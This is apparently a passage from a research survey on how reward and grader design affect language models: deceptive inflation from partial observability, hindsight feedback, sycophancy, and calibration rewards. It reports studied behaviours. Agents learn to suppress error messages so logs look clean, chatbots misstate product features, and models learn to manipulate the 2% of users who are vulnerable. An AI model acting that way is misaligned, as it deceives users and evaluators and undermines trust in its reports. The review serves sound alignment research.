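Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a policy that has full information about its situation while the evaluator has only part of it. The evaluator in their model is honest and fairly rational. On seeing some evidence, such as a log file, the evaluator considers every course of events that could have produced it, weighs each by how likely it seems, and averages their values. Ordinary RLHF treats the resulting preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything. It therefore trains the policy to maximise

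estimated return = Σ (probability the evaluator gives to each possible course of events) × (its true return),

where the return is the total reward from a course of events. Two courses of events that leave the same evidence always get the same estimate, even if one is much worse.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics processors. The evaluator sees only the log. The return is 11 for a successful installation, 1 for stopping after the drivers, and −4 for a visible failure. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which lowers the return by a further penalty r. After a hidden failure, the log is identical to the one produced by stopping after the drivers.

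If r = 1 and the installation succeeds half the time, the evaluator's estimate depends on how strongly they suspect a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| Strategy | True average return | Estimate at 20% suspicion | Estimate at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −0.2 | −4.4 |

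An evaluator with 20% suspicion values the ambiguous log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2 and a visible failure at −4. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though this lowers the true return. Hiding errors raises the evaluator's score whenever the suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to the evaluator than the ideal policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it by more.

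Greater suspicion fixes this case but can cause a different error. If the installation succeeded only 20% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying would average −1. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion would value the log of an honest stop at −4.4, so the agent would learn to attempt the installation with errors visible to avoid looking dishonest. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices true return to stop the evaluator from underestimating it.

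Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always leave the same evidence. If the truly best policy is not optimal under ordinary RLHF, and the policy that is optimal under ordinary RLHF is not truly best, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds even if evaluators are careful and unmoved by rhetoric, and even if the policy has no intention to mislead. The theorem does assume that the evaluator doesn't know the policy exactly. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would discount clean logs by the right amount, which would remove the incentive to hide them. A reward model in ordinary training can't make this adjustment, because its parameters usually stay fixed while the policy changes.

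The theory fits the reading task quite well. A reward model without the story can score invented quotations as highly as genuine ones, so the policy isn't penalized for inventing evidence. With the story, the reward model can tell them apart. However, the theory assumes a policy with full information, while the policy in the original reading task had very little.

Lang and colleagues also tested whether training could correct for the evaluator's limited view. They gave the learning procedure an exact description of what a simulated evaluator believed after seeing each log. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

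The method failed because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether the evaluator values the two differently. The corrected procedure may therefore highly reward suppressing errors without contradicting any of the feedback. These experiments involved no language models. Developers also rarely know exactly what their evaluators believe, so showing evaluators more of what happened may be easier than reconstructing their beliefs afterwards.

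### Feedback after the consequences

An evaluator can read a whole conversation and still not know whether the advice was good. For example, a shopper may rate a confident recommendation highly, then discover that the product lacks the feature they needed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback given after the evaluator has seen the consequences of a decision.

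The main experiment is a simulated shop. The chatbot sees a table with the prices and eight features of three products. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, who talks to the chatbot, buys one product or none, and compares the service with that in another conversation. In the immediate condition, the customer makes this comparison right after the conversation. In the "partial hindsight" condition, the customer first learns whether the purchase met their requirement.

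The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

They trained Llama-2-7B with proximal policy optimization on both kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, reached 0.97, but true utility was −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1 and suitable purchases score above zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. In one example, a customer needed an 8K television, and none of the three televisions had that resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two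 of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

This is close to a clean grader swap. The starting model, the task, the algorithm and the model playing the customer were the same, and the main difference was what the customer knew when giving feedback. Unlike in the reading experiments, the chatbot had access to the facts throughout. It could have answered truthfully, but it learned to mislead when its grader lacked the facts.

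Hindsight improved the results because it showed the grader whether the product met the requirement. The utility measure depends mainly on this, so the better-informed grader was also much closer to the oracle reward. Hindsight may help less on tasks where the important consequences are harder to identify.

Liang and colleagues checked the result with 200 people recruited online. Each interacted with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B that the researchers had trained with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

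| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, participants were almost equally satisfied with the two models. Ratings collected at the end of each chat would have given a company no reason to prefer the more truthful one. For the model trained on immediate feedback, these early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with replies written in advance, so the very small p-values (around 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility) probably overstate how well the result would hold across other conversations.

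Liang and colleagues simulate consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful. They argue that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the policy's answer cannot influence it. Immediate feedback depends on what the customer expects, so the chatbot can improve it by exaggerating a product's features. Exaggeration does not improve the simulated outcome, which depends on the product chosen. To test the argument, they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model. The smaller model's simulations were less accurate, but true utility with proximal policy optimization was still +0.12, compared with +0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 with no simulation.

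The simulation must also run far enough into the future. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step, and the evaluator sees N steps, the comparison between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when the evaluator sees only the present, about 3.1 when it sees ten steps ahead and about 0.13 when it sees forty. The main consequence of a shopping decision appears almost at once, but medical or financial advice may take years to go wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of cause and effect.

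The effects of training in the shop carried over to other tasks to some extent. The starting model had an average accuracy of 0.44 on the hallucination questions of TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness. Training on immediate feedback lowered this slightly, to 0.43, while training with hindsight instead raised it to 0.50.

Hindsight works in the shop because customers want a product that meets their needs, and they rate the chatbot lower once they learn that the product doesn't. It would help less with an evaluator who knows the facts and still prefers an answer that agrees with their own opinion.

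## Whether sycophancy comes from the grader's preferences

Giving evaluators more information does little to reduce a preference for agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

They first tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. All five had been trained on human feedback, so the test could not show how assistants trained without it would behave.

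### What people and reward models favour

The researchers also examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these labels which answer the annotator had chosen. It was right about 71.3% of the time on new pairs, almost as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

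Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, but no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, so the data contain a modest preference for agreement that competes with a preference for truth.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision, to test whether graders prefer truthful answers to sycophantic ones. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer explained corrections,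 but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates with the help of a reward model, while people wrote the bare corrections without any such selection. Detail and polish may explain much of the gap. The crowd-workers were also judging someone else's misconception and could not look anything up, so they may have made mistakes simply because they did not know who was right.

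### Selecting answers and training on them

Sharma and colleagues also compared two versions of the Claude 2 reward model. One scored answers as usual, and the other first received a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers regardless of the user's opinions and the assistant agreed. The prompts, candidate answers and model parameters stayed the same. When each version picked the best of up to 32 candidates, the usual version consistently picked more sycophantic answers.

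In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers about each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model's top choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an oracle that always preferred truthful answers, the figure was about 25%, presumably because the remaining cases had no truthful candidate. The ordinary reward model therefore chose a truthful answer in about a third of the cases where one existed.

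This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, involves no training. It can only pick from answers the model already gives, and a choice on one prompt doesn't affect the next. Its results can also be the opposite of those from training. Picking answers with the ordinary reward model reduced mimicry, in which an assistant repeats a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, but mimicry increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different starting models, so the algorithm may not be the only reason for the difference.

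Feedback sycophancy, which means praising a text more when the user likes it, also increased during Claude 2's training. In a separate run with a 52-billion-parameter assistant and another reward model, both feedback sycophancy and the tendency to change factual answers to fit a user's guess increased. Mimicry showed no clear trend. Neither run was repeated with a different grader, and Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. The results show that these reward models did not remove sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence that the reward models caused it.

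### From biased judgments to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues work out when annotators' bias produces a reward that favours agreement. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and pair each answer that agrees with each answer that corrects the user. Let P be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is then

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)),

with the average taken over pairs of answers from the starting policy. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators exactly and the data are unlimited, B equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. By the covariance rule, light training then makes agreement more common whenever B is positive.

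B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model has to give the absurd answers very low scores to fit their heavy losses, which lowers the average for agreement.

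Real reward models also make errors. If every preference probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by ε on average, the reward gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, any B above 0.22 guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement, and a steady 56% preference for agreeing answers is enough to exceed that threshold.

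Training then increases the effect of the gap. Suppose 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with the false claim, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. Under the tilting formula, the share that agrees rises to 54% at b = 2 and 76% at b = 4, even though the grader's bias stays the same.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim:

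penalty = max(0, log(m₁ / m₀) / b),

where m₁ is the starting policy's average of exp(b · r) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. In the example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 30%. They prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while keeping it no more sycophantic than the starting policy.

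The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there at the start. It also requires the developer to know which users are wrong and to detect agreement reliably, even when an answer only hints at it. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

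One study tested how often reward models favour agreement. It used prompts from the test set by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first one. A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. Larger reward models did no better.

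As the gap in average scores predicted, increasing N in best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and lowered it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after training with proximal policy optimization, but this only compares the model before and after training with one grader.

The 30–40% estimate is rough. The agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect an encouraging tone. Some prompts also contained no error to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

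### Users as graders

Annotators usually judge replies to someone else's question, whereas votes on Chatbot Arena and thumbs-up ratings in a chat window come from the person who wrote the prompt. That person may mark down an answer because it contradicts them or because they hold the misconception it corrects. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent annotators.

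In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes such a regression to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training. This is evidence that the problem can reach a commercial product, but it is not a controlled swap of graders.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

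This selective behaviour fits the tilting formula, which applies to each prompt separately. If a conversation shows that a user is easily manipulated, training can reinforce manipulation there without changing the replies to other people. This selectivity also makes the manipulation hard to find. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

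The experiment shows what a policy can learn from feedback that it can game, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often real users give such feedback. Collecting ratings after the consequences are known, as in the shopping experiments, would remove some of the incentive to game them, but many conversations have no clear outcome.

### Replacing approval with another reward

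A grader can also score answers without measuring approval. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method devised for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

For each true/false question, the policy writes 64 responses. Each contains an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The reward has two parts:

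information score = log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share),

prediction score = −(KL divergence of the response's prediction from the actual shares).

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions in the group. Suppose every response predicts that 75% will answer "true", but only 60% do. A "false" answer scores log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and a "true" answer scores log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. Every response also loses 0.05 for its inaccurate prediction. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted, and the grader can calculate these scores without knowing the correct answer.

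Now suppose the user insists on "true" and some responses follow the user. Once the predictions account for these responses, their answers are no longer surprisingly common. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers then receive higher rewards on average if the group is large enough. The proof treats the responses as survey respondents with their own beliefs. It compares rewards but doesn't show that training will reduce sycophancy.

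They tested the method on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with 800 training questions that each included a user's opinion. Their sycophancy score is the share of 100 test questions on which adding the opinion changes the model's answer. It fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%.

The three published baseline methods are not a clean comparison. They trained on the same 800 questions, but used each one both with and without the user's opinion, while the Truth Serum run used only the version with the opinion. The baselines also used the correct answers. The best of them, supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples, reduced sycophancy to 1% with about one eightieth of the computing power.

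The ablation runs are more informative because only the reward changed. The table includes another survey scoring rule, Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Mytsyk and colleagues tested under the same conditions. The plain prompt calls for only an answer, while the training prompt also calls for a prediction.

| Reward | Change in sycophancy, plain prompt (points) | Change in sycophancy, training prompt (points) |
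|---|---|---|
| Full Truth Serum | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Correctness only | −18.0 | −21.9 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | −20.9 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −24.0 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | +0.5 |

The correctness reward worked about as well as the full Truth Serum. With one run per reward and 100 test questions, the differences between them are too small to interpret. The information score's apparent success under the training prompt is misleading because the policy trained with it had collapsed into giving the same answer to every question.

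The theory doesn't easily explain why training on the prediction score alone substantially reduced sycophancy, since that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have discouraged agreement by promising a reward for answers that are more common than expected. The full method also failed to reduce sycophancy under the plain prompt in three of the five models they tried.

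The correctness run shows that a verifier can reduce sycophancy when the training prompts include users' opinions. Ordinary mathematics problems don't include any, so using a verifier to grade only those doesn't directly train the policy to resist a mistaken user. A more informative experiment would train one policy with a verifier and another with a reward model on the same prompts, then measure sycophancy in both. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't train a policy with a reward model, and Sharma and colleagues didn't train one with a verifier.

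### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Critics of the preference explanation point out that some sycophancy appears before any grader is involved. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting findings. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pre-trained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. More recent studies trace it to different stages of training.

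Yao and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours. In one, a model defers to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, it answers correctly, then abandons that answer when the user objects. They measured both in 13 versions of open models from five families. The versions came from stages between pre-training and release, and most had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

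Every base model, which had only been pre-trained, deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the effect had the same direction before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of this isn't deference to anyone, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement.

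The pattern was different when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model. The released models abandoned over half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, before the models learned from preference comparisons. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it increased at each stage. Preferences therefore can't be the whole explanation, and their effect seems to depend on the rest of the training. They may still have influenced the behaviour indirectly, since example conversations can come from assistants that learned from human feedback. Yao and colleagues compared stages that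 differ in both data and method, so their results can't isolate the grader's effect either.

Their measurements also show why counting switched answers can be a misleading way to measure sycophancy. They define a model's lead as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a base model with a lead of 1 will switch if the user's claim pushes it by 1.5. If post-training raises the lead to 5 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the claim's effect has doubled.

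In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed much less on most datasets. The sycophancy score of Mytsyk and colleagues counts changed answers, so it would also fall if training had only made the model more certain. Their accuracy gains suggest that the policy did improve, but a lower score could reflect either resistance to the user or greater confidence.

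## How the scoring rule changes a model's confidence

If the grader checks only correctness, flattery and rhetoric can't raise an answer's score, but the score also doesn't reflect how confident the model was. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states it tentatively or with complete certainty. Critics argue that this reward teaches models to guess and makes them overconfident. It is disputed whether the reward causes overconfidence or only fails to correct it.

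Under the covariance rule, training affects stated confidence and "I don't know" replies differently. If a model states its confidence as a percentage and the grader ignores the number, answers that are equally likely to be right earn the same reward on average, whatever confidence they state. Training therefore does not directly push the number up or down. But "I don't know" always earns 0, while even a poor guess sometimes earns 1. On any question the policy sometimes gets right, such replies have a negative covariance with reward, so training makes them rarer.

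### A reward for stating the right probability

Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, offer a remedy because they reward honest probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual correctness reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

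reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted term is zero only when q = p, so the policy does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

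The squared penalty matters because some other proper scoring rules fail here. The logarithmic rule adds log q to the reward for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table shows average rewards for a question where the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right.

| Response | 0-or-1 reward | RLCR reward | Correctness plus logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 100% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | Unlimited loss |
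| Best guess, 30% confidence | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0-or-1 reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it. With the logarithmic rule, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and saying so, unless its honest answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

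Damani and colleagues prove that a model gains nothing from deliberate errors if, at every stated confidence q, the penalty on a correct answer exceeds the penalty on a wrong one by no more than the bonus for correctness. With the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. With the logarithmic rule, the difference grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus works for every question. A larger bonus still greatly reduces the problem. With a bonus of 10, deliberate errors would raise the expected reward only when the best guess had less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

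The researchers tested this prediction in a small game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The policy trained with the logarithmic rule soon gave the invalid answer almost every time, which produced perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The policy trained with the Brier score kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

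On a realistic question-answering task, the logarithmic rule did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Damani and colleagues think collapse depends on the data and model size. Another likely reason is that the game's prompt suggested giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Without that suggestion, a policy may rarely write such an answer and so seldom be rewarded for it.

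The effect was more severe when the researchers removed the correctness bonus and trained a policy on the Brier score alone. The policy gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### What RLCR changed

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA that require combining information from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the policy would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained one policy with RLVR and another with RLCR, using the same version of GRPO for both. The table gives results on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and averages over six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science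 and common sense.

| Policy | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, the training task, but increased it on the other datasets. The RLVR policy reported close to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 on HotpotQA is about equal to its error rate. Since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, the base model's average confidence was at most about 93%, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. RLVR therefore raised confidence on both. Calibration error still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose even more, while on the other datasets accuracy hardly changed.

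One question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. All three models named the wrong person. The base model gave 95% confidence, the RLVR policy 100% and the RLCR policy 25%.

A model that is always certain can also get a low ECE if the questions are easy. On CommonsenseQA, where both trained policies got about 91% of questions right, RLVR had an ECE of 0.09 and RLCR 0.30. The RLVR policy's usual near-certainty was close to its actual accuracy, while the RLCR policy was underconfident. But the RLCR policy's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, while RLVR's was 0.50, no better than guessing.

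The output format changed along with the reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grader. During training, the RLCR policy wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence number for every question, which the RLVR policy never did. To get a confidence number from the RLVR policy, the researchers added a sentence after its finished answer stating that thinking time was over and leaving the confidence for the policy to fill in.

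They partly separated the two changes by altering the prompts at test time. When they asked the RLVR policy to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere. When they told the RLCR policy to skip its analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. Prompting at test time therefore explains little of the difference. The experiments do not include a policy that states its confidence throughout training but is rewarded only for correctness. Such a policy would show how much of the improvement comes from practice with the format.

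Another of their runs comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. The researchers started from the finished RLVR policy and applied the Brier score only to the text of the analysis and the confidence number, leaving the reasoning and answer out of the update. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, so the policy had mostly learned how often it was right overall. Its Brier score of 0.24 is what a model would get by stating 62% confidence on every question.

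RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is only modestly better than that, so its very low ECE on HotpotQA makes it look better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than it is. It did better on test questions with some relevant paragraphs removed. A missing paragraph is a much clearer reason for doubt than a subtle mistake in reasoning. On those questions, its AUROC was 0.80 and its Brier score was 0.19, compared with about 0.25 for a constant confidence equal to its average accuracy.

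A developer could also keep the 0-or-1 reward and train a second model to estimate whether each answer is right. In the experiment, this classifier had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, slightly worse than RLCR. It was also worse than RLCR at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on unfamiliar tasks (AUROC of 0.58 versus 0.68), and it required training and running another large model. Still, its results weaken the argument that developers must change the policy's reward to get usable confidence estimates.

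### Whether the pattern holds in other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other starting models and with mathematics problems as training data. Lee and Lee (2026) then reran RLVR and RLCR in *RL-ARC*, adding a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows average ECE on datasets outside the training task. The two studies used different sets of test questions, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

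| Study | Starting model | Training task | Before training | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
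| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

RLCR helps consistently, while the harm from RLVR varies from no change to a rise of 0.14. In the three runs with the largest rises, the policies were overconfident and their accuracy on the same datasets also fell by four to six points. Most of these models were already badly overconfident before reinforcement learning. For stated confidence, the evidence fits the view that correctness rewards mainly fail to fix existing overconfidence and sometimes make it worse.

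The new runs also cast doubt on the claim that RLCR improves calibration without lowering accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, its average accuracy on mathematics was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with RLVR. Lee and Lee found a larger loss of two points with the same model (54.8% against 56.9%) and more than seven with the Llama model (52.1% against 59.5%). These results don't contradict the proof, which concerns the best possible policy and not how quickly training finds it. One possible cause is that RLCR rewards improvement on hard questions less. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected 0-or-1 reward, but only 0.03 to RLCR's expected reward of p².

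RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, also has the policy report its confidence in its reasoning, r. It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward, which is a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This penalty is meant to allow high confidence only when both the answer and the reasoning seem sound. Compared with RLCR, RL-ARC lowered ECE outside the mathematics training data from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model. It also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

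The extra penalty changes which stated confidence gets the highest reward. If both multiples are 1, the best confidence q for an answer with probability p of being right is p / (1 + p(1 − p)). An answer with a 50% chance of being right then does best with a stated confidence of 40%, so the combined reward is no longer proper and favours mild understatement. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so understatement would lower their ECE there even if they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The results partly fit this explanation. Outside the training task, RL-ARC and RLCR had the same AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B (0.54) and for the Llama model (0.64), and only Qwen3-8B improved, from 0.66 to 0.69.

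The formula doesn't explain every result. With only the penalty on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than with the full method, even though a policy could avoid that penalty by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, without changing q. The policy may have learned to lower its stated confidence and q together.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

A verifier ignores stated confidence, but a reward model processes it along with the rest of the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence alone affects the reward. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

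In the most direct test, both answers in a pair were identical except for the confidence number. The reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even when the answer was the worse one from its original pair. In another test, the better answer received a low number and the worse answer a high one, and the models preferred the worse answer much more often than without the numbers. The numbers were random, so they carried no information about quality.

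By the covariance rule, training against such a reward model should directly raise stated confidence, whereas the 0-or-1 reward does not. Consistent with this, two models' answers on CommonsenseQA clustered at the highest confidence levels after preference training but were spread more widely before it. These models are now old, and the comparison shows only the direction of the effect.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections that don't need an answer key. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the answer people preferred in a pair and low confidence on the other. Its weakness is that people may have preferred a persuasive wrong answer, in which case the reward model learns to favor high confidence in that answer.

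The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence number, scores the bare answer, and then calculates

reward = s + 2 · (s − m) · (q − 0.5),

where s is the score of the bare answer, m is a running average of recent scores, and q is the stated confidence. An answer that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if the policy stated 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 below loses 0.8. This discourages certainty about poor answers, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment changes in a straight line with q, so the best choice is always 100% or 0%, depending on whether the policy expects to beat the average. A policy that is 60% sure has no reason to say so.

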